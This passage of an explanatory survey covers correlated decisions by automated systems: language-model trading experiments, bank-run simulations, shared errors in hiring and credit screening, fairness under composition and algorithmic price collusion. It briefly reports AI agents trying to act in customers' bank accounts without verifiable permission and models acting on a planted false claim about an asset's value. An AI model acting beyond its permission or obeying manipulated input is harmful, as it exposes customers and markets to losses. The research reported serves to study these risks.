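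Most importantly, the experimenters built the shared misinformation into the third experiment by giving every trader the same false claim in every round, along with an instruction to act on it. Traders who fully obeyed would hold the price roughly 20–23% below the true value (1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.80 and 1 ÷ 1.30 ≈ 0.77), whether they were language models or people. The noise traders did better partly because they could not read the claim. The result does show that the models often failed to resist such commentary, even though they could also see a fair-value signal. The experiment did not test how often a whole market would face the same false claim, or whether human traders would resist it better.

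### Language models that herd less than people

An earlier study by Hansen and Lee at the Federal Reserve, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), seems to point the other way. They repeated an experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had run with 32 financial professionals in London. The traders deal in an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each gets a private signal, a white or blue label that is right 70% of the time, and sees what earlier traders did. A trader who ignores the signal and follows the crowd is herding.

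Hansen and Lee replaced the professionals with four language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro). In the version where following one's own signal is always best, the models fully followed theirs in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. In a version where the price adjusts slowly, so that following the crowd can be profitable, the figures were 97% and 51%. The models never herded in either version.

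Some of this independence came from ignoring what earlier trades revealed. In nearly two-thirds of their written explanations, the models worked out the asset's value from their own signal alone, as 70 after good news or 30 after bad. In one session, when the price had fallen to 15.52, an agent reasoned that the asset was worth 30 even with bad news, and bought. Any other agent that reasons this way will also buy at that price, whatever its signal. Such behaviour is correlated but isn't herding, because the agents aren't copying each other.

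Two variations make the result look less secure. In one, the prompt indicated whenever herding was the most profitable choice, and the models herded in 47% of decisions in the slow-price version. Trading firms would presumably tune their models for profit too. In the other, red stood for good news and green for bad. Claude 3.5 got every decision wrong, while Claude 3.7 behaved much as before. On average across the four models, about a quarter of decisions were wrong.

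If traders were spread evenly over the four models, about a quarter of them would be wrong. If they all picked the same model without knowing about the flaw, there would be a one-in-four chance that nearly all of them were wrong at once. The expected number of errors is the same in both markets, so the average does not distinguish a monoculture from a diverse market.

### Running for the exit

*Ex Machina*, by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues at the European Central Bank and elsewhere, simulates a mutual fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom can withdraw early. Investors who withdraw get 1, while those who stay get a return that depends on the state of the economy, θ, and on how many others withdraw, because the fund has to sell assets at a loss to pay them.

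At θ = 0.6, for example, staying yields 1.20 if everyone stays, but only about 0.79 if the other 29 leave. The better choice is the one everyone else makes. Below θ = 0.5, leaving is better whatever the others do, and above about 0.77, staying is.

The study compared decisions learned by trial and error with decisions reached by reasoning. The trial-and-error programs trained for 500,000 rounds using Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's payoff and updates it after every round. The reasoning systems were separate copies of the language model DeepSeek R1, which were given a description of the fund and produced a decision.

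In the range where the right choice depends on what the others do, the learners all left when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was above. The language models split, although they were identical and had identical prompts. Some predicted that the others would stay and stayed themselves, while others predicted the worst or made no prediction and left. The experimenters had set the models' randomness to zero, so only tiny numerical differences between runs can have caused the split.

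The learners' tendency to act alike became a problem when the fund could go bust. Anand and colleagues changed the payoff for staying so that, if nobody left, it was 2 with probability θ and zero with probability 1 − θ. This kept the average payoff the same. The language models hardly changed their behaviour, but the learners began to leave even when the economy was strong.

The update rule explains why. Each new result gets a weight of 10%, so every default cuts a learner's estimate of the value of staying by a tenth. At θ = 0.8, staying returns 1.6 on average if nobody leaves. After five defaults in a row, an estimate that started at 1.6 falls to 1.6 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.94, below the certain 1 from leaving. The chance that five given rounds all end in default is only about 1 in 3,000, but a long training run contains many chances for it to happen. From then on the learner mostly leaves, so it rarely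 finds out that staying would have returned more. Researchers call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and never sat on any stove again, even a cold one. The 30 learners share no model, but they separately reach the same mistake because they learn in the same way from the same kind of experience.

When each investor received a slightly different private estimate of θ, the language models all adopted the same kind of rule, which was to leave if the estimate was below a threshold. At θ = 0.55, 16 of them left and 14 stayed. Their reasoning had become more alike, but they still acted differently because they had received different estimates.

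### Why the results are compatible

The three studies gave their agents different things in common:

| Experiment | What the agents shared | What differed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues, scenarios | The scenario | The model | Correlated responses |
| Ross and colleagues, false commentary | Model and commentary | Little | Errors in the same direction |
| Hansen and Lee | Model and trading history | Private signals | No herding without special prompts |
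| Anand and colleagues, language models | Model and prompt | Tiny numerical differences | Split decisions when others' choices mattered |
| Anand and colleagues, learners | Learning method and payoffs | Random trials during training | Joint decisions, sometimes bad ones |

Hansen and Lee's models relied on private signals, which the experimenters had made different. Each signal is wrong 30% of the time, so if eight traders each follow their own, the probability that all eight are wrong is 0.3⁸, or about 1 in 15,000. If all eight follow the same signal, they are all wrong 30% of the time. A model that follows its own signal rather than the crowd is therefore a stabilising influence only if the other models have different signals. Hansen and Lee suggest that AI might make investors' reactions more varied, but say that model monoculture was not the focus of their work.

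Ross and colleagues separate the sources of correlation by dividing the variance of a model's non-corrective behaviour into a part common to its model family, a part common to everyone in the market, and a part of its own. Suppose these are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. Two traders using the same family then have a correlation of 0.3, and two using different families have a correlation of 0.1. In a very large market, the floor is 0.3 with one family and 0.2 with two equally popular families, and it never falls below 0.1, however many families there are. Using different models reduces only the shared errors that come from the models, so errors that come from a shared news feed remain.

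*Ex Machina* reports that even identical models with identical information made different choices when the problem had no single right answer. This disagreement is hard to rely on. It disappeared at the extremes of θ, where the right choice was clear, and a line in the prompt about what others usually do might remove it at intermediate values too.

Seung Jung Lee, who co-wrote the Federal Reserve study, has since co-written a theoretical paper on shared models, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026). Nagaraj and Lee show that if many agents depend on one foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others build on), a flaw in it creates a risk that adding more agents cannot dilute. This follows from assuming a common shock, much as the floor follows from a positive ρ. Their numbers are illustrative, and they name calibration to real deployments as the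 central open problem.

### How far finance meets the condition

Correlated models could move markets only if many firms used similar models and those models had real influence over trades. Britain has recent data on both. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published their fourth survey of AI in finance on 26 October 2026. Of 196 firms, 86% reported using AI, compared with 75% in 2024. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the mix of firms and the scope of the questions had changed, and that most of the detailed findings come from the 105 firms that answered the full survey.

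The surveyed firms already depend on a few suppliers. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, outside companies supply 53% of the AI systems that firms consider most important. The three largest cloud and computing providers account for 79% of reported relationships with such providers, and the three largest providers of access to models account for 54% of theirs. Even if the top three in each group had equal shares, two relationships picked at random would involve the same provider at least about 21% of the time for cloud services and 10% for models. These figures are not values of ρ, because two banks can use the same model for unrelated tasks, and two different models may learn the same patterns from overlapping data.

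Of the firms that answered the full survey, 80% use AI agents, but only 2% give them broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% expect agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers, even counting planned uses. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades. Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial groups and their local firms in July and August 2026. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* reports that 30% already used AI agents in their business, including for some trading-related work.

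Human approval weakens the correlation only if the people who approve trades sometimes disagree with the advice. If traders at many firms accept similar recommendations on the same morning, the market receives the same orders as it would from autonomous agents, though more slowly. The survey's count of agents that make recommendations doesn't show how often people overrule them.

Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned in a speech in Milan on 16 November 2026 that traders who use a small group of models trained on overlapping data could respond to news in similar ways. A shared flaw or manipulated input could then disrupt markets, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). Barr added that generative AI, which includes language models, was not yet widely used for autonomous trading, so his warning was about a possible future. This is consistent with the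 low autonomy that the British survey found. In a Federal Reserve survey published three days earlier, 87% of respondents named AI as a salient risk to the financial system. However, CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* lists their worries as cyberattacks, complex financing and disappointing AI earnings, rather than similar trading by models.

Barr also warned that ordinary bank customers' AI agents could move their money as soon as they detected a better interest rate or a sign of trouble at a bank. If many customers used similar agents, a bank run could unfold within minutes, as Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026) reports. Large banks have already found agents trying to act in customers' accounts without verifiable permission, though Barr named no banks and gave no numbers. In a bank run, as with the fund in *Ex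 Machina*, leaving is the better choice if enough others leave. The trial-and-error learners in *Ex Machina* left together even when the fund was sound, while copies of a single language model differed on whether to leave.

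## What happens to a person who is judged by many systems?

When automated systems screen job applicants or borrowers, correlated errors fall on particular people, whereas in a market they show up in the price. Each person is affected by the combined result of the systems' decisions. An applicant rejected by nine employers still has a job if a tenth hires them, but has none if all ten reject them. Researchers call combining systems "composition." Systems may work in parallel, as when several employers screen the same applicant, or in sequence, as when one system's score becomes another's input.

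### What separate audits leave open

Suppose five employers each use a program that wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants. If the programs err independently, the chance that all five reject a given good applicant is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If they make identical errors, all five reject the same 10% of good applicants. If no two programs wrongly reject the same person, every good applicant gets past at least four of them. An auditor who checks each employer separately finds a 10% error rate in all three cases.

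If two programs have the same error rate p, the chance that both reject a good applicant is p² + ρp(1 − p), where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With p = 10% and ρ = 0.3, that chance is 3.7%, compared with 1% if the errors were uncorrelated. An employer can find p from its own records but not ρ, because measuring ρ requires knowing what happened to the same applicants elsewhere.

Outcome homogenisation occurs when the same people receive the same bad result from many separate deciders. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures it by dividing the observed share of people who fail everywhere by the share expected if decisions were independent. In the example, the ratio is 1 for independent errors and 10,000 for identical ones. Ratios from different settings are hard to compare. If five employers each reject half of their applicants and always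 agree, the ratio is only 16 (0.5 ÷ 0.5⁵), although all five reject half of the applicants.

### Do real systems fail the same people?

Bommasani, Creel and their co-authors tested whether shared training data raises the ratio. They used records of 1,000 German credit contracts to train one model to predict whether a loan was good and another to predict whether it exceeded a set amount. The two models learned either from the same contracts or from separate random samples of the same size. Error rates were nearly identical either way, but with shared data both models were more often wrong about the same person. Other datasets generally showed the same pattern, and the difference shrank as the samples grew. The experiment counted any wrong prediction as a failure, including one in the person's favour, so it measured shared errors rather than shared refusals.

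Sharing a foundation model had less consistent effects. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, models trained from scratch shared more errors than models built on CLIP, a large model trained on images and text, when the task was to spot earrings and necklaces in celebrity photographs.

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, examined commercial products from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. They used eleven datasets covering three tasks, with three competing products for each task. In every dataset, all three products failed on the same item more often than independence predicts. The third column below multiplies the three error rates:

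| Dataset and task | Error rates of the three products | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIGIT, spoken commands | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| FER+, emotions in faces | 15.6%, 31.6%, 32.3% | 1.6% | 6.6% |
| WAIMAI, sentiment of text | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

Improving individual products did little to help people whom all the products misjudged. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon cut its error rate on WAIMAI by 2.5 percentage points. It corrected its errors on 78 texts that all three products had misjudged, but began to misjudge 78 others that its two competitors also got wrong, so the number of joint failures did not fall. Across all the improvements in the study, only 10% of the corrections were on items that both competitors got wrong, though such items made up 27% of the errors that could have been corrected.

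If several systems fail on the same person more often than they would if their errors were independent, that does not prove they share a component, because some cases are harder for every system. Suppose a fifth of good applicants have unusual careers, and each of five unrelated programs wrongly rejects 40% of them but only 2.5% of the rest. Each program then rejects 10% of good applicants overall. If their errors were independent, all five would reject the same good applicant one time in 100,000. In this example they do so about one time in 490, which is roughly 200 times as often.

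Toups and her or his co-authors found that difficulty explains part of the pattern.

Ten people labelled the emotion in each photograph. The products failed together more often on photographs the labellers disagreed on, but they also failed on some that nearly everyone labelled the same way. For difficulty to explain all the results, about a quarter of the items would have to be roughly 3.5 times harder than average.

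Human judges share errors too. On 656 photographs of skin lesions, two dermatologists were both wrong more often than they would be if their errors were independent, and by a wider margin than two diagnostic models. But the models' joint failure rate was 8.2 percentage points above the independence baseline for the darkest skin and 1.5 points below it for the lightest, while the dermatologists showed no significant difference by skin tone. These results come from only two models and two doctors, so they are weak evidence about either group in general.

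### Shared errors in hiring

Language models from different companies also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, as Ross and colleagues found with only seven models. Some of this agreement may arise because some wrong answers are more plausible than others.

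Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 résumés. In a simulated market, every firm advertised the same job and interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. That share would be 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if each firm ranked applicants independently at random, and 75% if all firms used the same ranking. Some of the applicants without interviews may have suited the job badly, so the 20% is not an error rate. Shared errors do not seem confined to vague requirements. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), errors common to more than half of the models were about as frequent for "hard" skills as for "soft" ones.

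*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data from pymetrics, a company that has job applicants play online games meant to measure traits such as planning and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in its database. The model then either recommended an applicant or did not. The data cover about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

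Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendations, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. If every position had independently rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, the figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. The study's own baseline, which uses each position's actual rejection rate, is also significantly below the observed figures. The data cover recommendations rather than hires, but the researchers argue that an employer with thousands of applications rarely considers someone the model did not recommend.

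They attribute the excess to the shared vendor, and compare it with an experiment in which other researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Joint rejections in that experiment were as common as would be expected if the companies' decisions were independent. But those researchers had made the résumés equally appealing, which removed the differences that would lead unrelated employers to agree. Real applicants differ, and some would do badly with any vendor. The pymetrics data therefore show that the same people failed repeatedly, but not how many of them a mix of vendors would have helped.

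When pymetrics ran 939 applicants through 495 of its models, every applicant received at least 52 recommendations. But people do not apply for every job. In a simulation where they applied only to jobs connected to their own by shared applicants, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

Pooling the results also hid racial differences. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants. The ratio of these rates, 0.90, passes the American four-fifths rule, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. When each position was tested separately, 10.6% of them failed for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin, and these positions received about 26% of Black applicants' applications.

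### How a more accurate algorithm can worsen hiring

Employers can also lose from shared screening. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate is worth the same to both firms, the firms hire in random order, and candidates accept any offer. Each firm can use its own recruiter, whose ranking is independent of the other recruiter's, or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

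Suppose one candidate is outstanding and the rest are ordinary. A recruiter ranks the outstanding candidate first 50% of the time, and the algorithm does so 70% of the time. A ranking that misses this candidate puts them far down the list. The chances of hiring the outstanding candidate are then:

| Rankings used | Each firm's chance | Chance that either firm succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Two recruiters | 37.5% each | 75% |
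| One recruiter, one algorithm | 32.5% with the recruiter, 52.5% with the algorithm | 85% |
| The algorithm twice | 35% each | 70% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. Together they then overlook the outstanding candidate more often than two less accurate recruiters would, because a second recruiter might notice someone the first missed, while the two firms using the algorithm share the same ranking. The problem disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough, which in this example means above 75%.

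Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate recruiters are, some more accurate algorithm produces this result if two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's top choice must be better, on average, than its second choice. Second, the firm that hires second must do better, on average, when its rival used a less accurate ranking. Some standard models of noisy rankings always meet these conditions. In another model, sharing a ranking makes no difference, and in one example with 15 candidates, a firm gains by using its competitor's ranking. The loss can also be small, about 4% in one example with three candidates.

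Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) later proved a limit on this loss for any number of firms and rankings, in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not Jon, who wrote the earlier paper with Raghavan.) Once no firm can gain by switching rankings, the total value of the people hired is at least half of the best achievable total. In the example above, the ratio is 70 ÷ 85, or 82%. The proof assumes that no hire has negative value and that every ranking is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. The loss can be unlimited if rankings can violate the second assumption without limit. The three researchers conclude that monoculture is "not that bad", but a guarantee that allows a loss of up to half is weak for an employer.

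### Fair parts and unfair wholes

Fairness audits miss the same problem as accuracy audits. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) uses a definition called individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar for the purpose of a task have similar chances of success. A distance measures how different two people are for that task, and their chances may not differ by more than that distance.

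Suppose Ana and Ben are equally qualified for a job and visit the same website. A job advertiser bids to reach each of them 60% of the time. A seller of household goods bids for Ana 80% of the time and for Ben 20%, because Ana is more likely to buy. Each advertiser treats them fairly by the standard of its own task. But if the seller wins whenever both bid, Ana sees the job advert 12% of the time (0.2 × 0.6) and Ben sees it 48% of the time (0.8 × 0.6).

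Dwork and Ilvento prove that, for any two tasks with non-trivial distance measures and any rule for settling ties, some pair of individually fair systems becomes unfair when they compete. As a remedy, they propose picking one advertiser at random and letting only that one decide whether to show its advert. If each advertiser is equally likely to be picked, Ana and Ben each see the job advert 30% of the time. The drawback is that people see fewer adverts overall.

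Correcting a group average may not help the people who lost out. Suppose half of all qualified women are mothers, and a seller of household goods always outbids a job advertiser for the chance to show them adverts. If the job advertiser reaches 50% of qualified men, it can also reach 50% of qualified women by showing its advert to all those who are not mothers. A report by gender would show equal reach, although no mother sees the advert.

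Unfairness can also arise without competition, when a person needs only one success in several tries. Suppose one applicant has a 10% chance with each employer and another has 15%, and 5 points is the largest gap considered fair. After five independent applications, their chances of at least one offer are about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵) and 56% (1 − 0.85⁵). The gap is now 15 points, even though every employer stayed within the limit. It eventually closes as both chances approach 100%, but that takes dozens of applications. Over the first five applications, the ratio between the chances falls from 1.5 to about 1.36, so whether inequality has grown depends on the measure used.

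The calculation assumes that the employers decide independently. If all five acted on the same result from the same program, the applicants' chances would stay at 10% and 15%. The gap would remain within the limit, but both applicants would be much worse off. Independent decisions make further applications worthwhile, but they also widen the gap between the applicants.

Fairness does survive when a fair set of systems already gives everyone at least a 50% chance of succeeding at least once, and the fair system added to it also gives everyone at least a 50% chance. For instance, if one person has a 50% chance on each try and another has 60%, their chances of succeeding at least once in two tries are 75% and 84%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 9.

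Sometimes a person needs favorable decisions from several systems. Dwork and Ilvento describe a university that admits ten equally able students, two of whom can pay for themselves and eight of whom need financial aid. If the aid office offers every student a full package with the same probability, say 50%, it treats them all alike. But the two who can pay are certain to attend, while each of the others has only a 50% chance.

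Conversely, parts that look unfair can make a fair whole. If the aid office instead gives money only to the eight who need it, and has enough for all of them, it treats equally able students differently. The office would fail an audit based on academic ability alone, yet all ten students can now attend.

### Errors that travel through records

When systems work in sequence, a later system may receive only what an earlier one recorded. Suppose one program labels programmers by skill and another invites people to interviews based on the label alone. Dwork and Ilvento note that if the labelling is fair, the invitations will be fair too. But labelling mistakes also carry over to the invitations, because the second program cannot distinguish a skilled programmer given a low label by mistake from someone whose low label is correct.

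A shared record can also make otherwise unrelated systems err together. In the earlier example of five employers, suppose 5% of good applicants have a false entry in a record that every employer trusts. Each employer also makes independent errors, which bring its total error rate to 10%. All five employers would then reject about one good applicant in 20, compared with one in 100,000 if all their errors were independent. Using different programs would not prevent these shared errors, as with traders who share a news feed.

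The pymetrics system stored each applicant's game results and reused them for any application within the next 330 days. An applicant who played badly once, perhaps because of illness, therefore had that result used in every pymetrics application for most of a year. Each employer's model weighted the results differently, which gave some protection. However, 42 models served more than one employer, and an applicant to two positions that used the same model received the same score for both.

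Credit records can add a feedback loop. Dwork and Ilvento point out that the many credit inquiries from a long loan search may affect the applicant's credit score. Suppose a borrower starts with a 15% chance of approval and loses one percentage point with each inquiry. Five applications then give a 50% chance of at least one loan, compared with 56% if inquiries had no effect. Each lender has a reason to look at recent inquiries, but when they all do, each application lowers the borrower's chance of approval at the next lender.

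### Does scale make an arbitrary rejection wrong?

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that an arbitrary decision by one employer is not usually a moral wrong, but that arbitrariness becomes a moral concern when the same arbitrary rule shuts a person out of a broad range of opportunities. Cathy O'Neil described such a case in 2016. Kyle Behm applied for job after job without success, and eventually learned that all the employers used the same hiring algorithm. It seems to have marked him down because of a mental health condition.

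In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) defend shared algorithms against this objection. They mainly argue that the number of jobs does not depend on how employers rank people. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one under any system. Even with a shared algorithm, a person rejected by one employer may be hired by another, since the runner-up for one job may be the top remaining candidate for the next. With many different algorithms, a person whom every employer ranks second can still end up without a job.

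The simulations by Kim and colleagues support part of this defence. With 60 applicants and 30 jobs, those who found work got employers they liked better when all firms used one language model, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job under the shared model, but multiplied it by seven when firms ranked people at random. A shared model therefore gives less of an advantage to people who are able to apply widely. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when outcomes follow from one algorithm.

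Creel has since developed the objection further in an unpublished manuscript, which Hedden and Raghavan discuss. She argues that people excluded by a system could reasonably reject it if an alternative that imposes little burden would reduce such exclusion without merely moving it to others. She proposes that each employer add some randomness to its screening so that more people get a human reader. With a fixed number of jobs, this changes who goes without work but not how many do. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether human consideration is valuable in itself. Hedden and Raghavan accept that an interview can bring confidence and practice, but think consideration without a job is often worth little.

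They also reply to the argument that fairness requires giving everyone a chance. The philosopher John Broome holds that people's chances should match the strength of their claims. Suppose two candidates' claims would justify chances of 90% and 10%. An algorithm that always picks the stronger candidate gives them 100% and 0%, which is closer to that ideal than a coin toss. Their reply works only if the algorithm recognises the stronger claim, and the complaint about arbitrary rules is that it may not.

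A shared algorithm might also leave the same people without work year after year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent performance, and they regard a system that scores people permanently as a caricature. The pymetrics record came close to permanent scoring for 330 days at a time, so for those applicants the defence depends on a responsiveness that the real system lacked.

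The argument based on a fixed number of jobs is strong for hiring, but it does not apply to every decision. Diagnosing one patient correctly does not prevent another from being diagnosed correctly, and a welfare benefit may be open to everyone who qualifies. If every system wrongly fails the same patient or claimant, nobody else receives what that person lost.

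## Can pricing programs raise prices together without any agreement?

Pricing programs used by competing sellers can harm all of the sellers' customers, whereas a hiring algorithm shared by employers harms particular applicants. Algorithmic collusion here means that pricing programs keep prices above the competitive level, with or without an agreement between their owners. Many economists use "collusion" only for high prices that firms sustain by punishing anyone who undercuts them, which leaves out several other ways programs can arrive at high prices.

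### Two benchmark prices

Suppose two shops, A and B, sell similar products that cost them nothing to supply. Each shop's daily sales are 480 − 90 × its own price + 60 × the other shop's price. Their daily profits at three pairs of prices are:

| A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | $4.00 | $1,440 | $1,440 |
| $8.00 | $8.00 | $1,920 | $1,920 |
| $5.33 | $8.00 | $2,560 | $640 |

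The competitive price is $4, because at that point neither shop can gain by changing its own price alone. A single owner of both shops would charge $8, the joint monopoly price. Two separate owners would normally find $8 hard to sustain, since either could earn an extra $640 a day by cutting to $5.33.

Now suppose each owner installs a program whose only goal is that owner's profit. If a tester runs it against a rival that always charges $4, a competent program will settle on $4 as well. Prices can rise in several ways, but only when the program competes with another program.

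### Learned retaliation

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let pairs of Q-learning programs compete in a simulated market. Like the trial-and-error learners in the mutual fund experiment, these programs start with no knowledge of their environment. But each also remembers both sellers' prices from the previous period, and so can respond to them. It works as follows:

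1. The program keeps a table with an entry for every combination of the two previous prices and its own next price. With 15 possible prices, that makes 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. Each entry estimates the long-run profit from charging that price in that situation.
2. In each period, the program usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks a price at random. The random choices become rarer over time.
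3. After seeing its profit, the program updates the entry it has just used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate for the next period)

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ, which is below 1, sets how much future profit counts. The programs can communicate only through their prices.

Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome by the profit gain:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

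If each shop in the example earned $1,800 a day, the profit gain would be (1,800 − 1,440) / (1,920 − 1,440), or 75%. In the simulations, the average profit gain was between 70% and 90% across a wide range of settings for learning and experimentation.

To find out why neither program undercut the other, the researchers waited until both had settled and then forced one to cut its price for a single period. The other program then cut its price too. Both raised their prices gradually after that, and in most cases they were back at the old level after five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut lost the program more profit than it gained. In the example of the two shops, undercutting earns A an extra $640 on the first day. But if both prices then drop to $4, A earns $480 a day less than it would have by staying at $8, so two days of low prices more than cancel the gain.

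Programs with no memory, which cannot retaliate, made only small profit gains, and so did programs that gave little weight to the future. This supports the view that retaliation keeps prices high.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, dispute this. They reproduced both the high prices and the response to a forced price cut, and examined the programs with learning switched off. They conclude that the retaliation deters only a price cut that no profit-maximising seller would choose, and that prices stay high because the programs never try the cuts that would raise their profits. This is hard to reconcile with another check by Calvano and colleagues. In about half of the sessions of their main experiment, neither program could have earned more by switching strategy while its rival's stayed fixed. Across all sessions, the programs earned on average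 only 0.2% less than they could have by switching. If Lopes de Moraes and De Losso are right, a regulator who finds that a program retaliates cannot assume that retaliation is the reason for its high prices.

### Experiments that move together

Programs can also reach high prices without seeing each other's prices. *Algorithmic Collusion* (Hansen, Misra and Pai, 2021) studied programs that each treat their owner as the only seller. Each program scores a price by its average profit so far, plus a bonus that is larger for prices it has seldom tried, and then charges the price with the highest score. For a real monopolist, this method is certain to find the most profitable price in the long run.

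The simulated market was the two-shop example with every price divided by ten. On the example's original scale, typical prices ended at about $4.70 when random noise in the profits was large and about $7.50 when it was small. The share of simulations in which the two sellers' prices nearly matched rose from 3% to 69%.

When there is little noise, two identical programs get similar results, so they tend to try the same prices at the same time. If A alone raises its price from $4 to $5, it loses 90 sales a day. If B makes the same change, A loses only 30. A program that ignores B will estimate that customers are a third as sensitive to price as they really are. When the two prices always move together, A's profit is its price × (480 − 30 × its price), which is highest at a price of $8.

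Hansen and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for a market with two possible prices and no noise. From the third period on, both programs always charge the same price, and the share of periods with the low price shrinks towards zero. This happens even though each seller would earn more by charging the low price, whatever the other charged.

However, the effect depends on how the programs choose prices. When they instead charged the price with the best record 99% of the time and a random price 1% of the time, prices stayed close to competitive at every level of noise.

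Hansen and colleagues also looked at 830 popular products on Amazon. For products whose demand seemed steadiest, judging by the flow of new reviews, the two leading sellers' prices moved together more closely and were higher relative to other sellers' prices. The theory predicts this pattern, but the researchers could not see the sellers' programs or costs. The two sellers' prices were most closely correlated when neither appeared to use a program that follows competitors' prices. Those sellers may have used programs that ignore competitors, as in the theory, or no program at all.

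### Speed and commitment

Suppose shop B changes its price once a week, while A's program checks B's price every hour and charges whatever earns A the most. B has less reason to cut its price, because A will respond before B has won many customers. B does best at $4.57, and A responds with $4.19. B earns about $1,463 a day and A about $1,580, both more than they would earn at the competitive price, although neither has learned to collude.

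Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, analysed this mechanism and looked for signs of it among five large American online retailers. They recorded hourly prices of allergy drugs for about a year and a half. Two retailers could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily and two weekly. For identical products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers about 30% more. The two fast retailers also changed their prices more often in the days after a weekly retailer changed its own.

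Brown and MacKay estimate that the difference in pricing technology raised average prices by 5% compared with a market in which all five retailers set prices simultaneously. The estimate comes from a model fitted to the data because nobody observed the same retailers with equal technology. The retailers may also differ in other ways that affect their prices.

In a letter to the British competition authority, MacKay and Brown write that slower sellers may "give up" on price competition, although "they are not colluding". WTOP's *What's 'algorithmic coercion'* (2026) reports that MacKay found in later work that such pricing could leave consumers worse off than open collusion would. MacKay said the research did not cover which companies do this.

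A simple rule can have a larger effect than speed alone. If A's program always copies B's price, B loses only 30 sales for each dollar it adds to its price, and B's best price is $8. Customers might welcome A's promise to match any competitor's price without noticing that the promise removes B's reason to offer a lower price.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that high prices can arise even if one seller ignores the other's prices. The first seller uses a "no-regret" program, which in the long run earns at least as much as the best single fixed price would have earned against the same rival prices. The second seller then picks a pricing policy that works well against that program.

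For example, suppose all customers buy from the cheaper seller and will pay up to $1. The second seller charges $1 on 51% of days and 50 cents on the rest, in random order. The first seller's program can charge 49 cents and sell every day, or charge 99 cents and sell on 51% of days. The higher price brings in slightly more (0.51 × 99 ≈ 50.5 cents a day), so the program learns to charge 99 cents. Customers then pay about 75 cents on average. Supply costs nothing in this example, so ordinary competition would have pushed the price close to zero.

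The second seller cannot threaten anyone, because its prices do not depend on what the first seller does. The first seller's program only learns from its sales. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that if the second seller does at least as well as it would by pricing at random, both sellers earn at least a fixed share of the monopoly revenue. The guaranteed share is small, but their numerical calculations suggest that customers pay at least about 74% of the monopoly price.

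Prices depend on the combination of programs the two sellers use. In the same simple market, prices fall to the competitive level if both sellers use no-regret programs of a common type. Other researchers had proposed a stricter no-regret standard as a test for non-collusive programs and shown that prices are competitive when both sellers' programs meet it. But prices can still be near the monopoly level if only one seller's program meets the standard.

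### Language models that set prices

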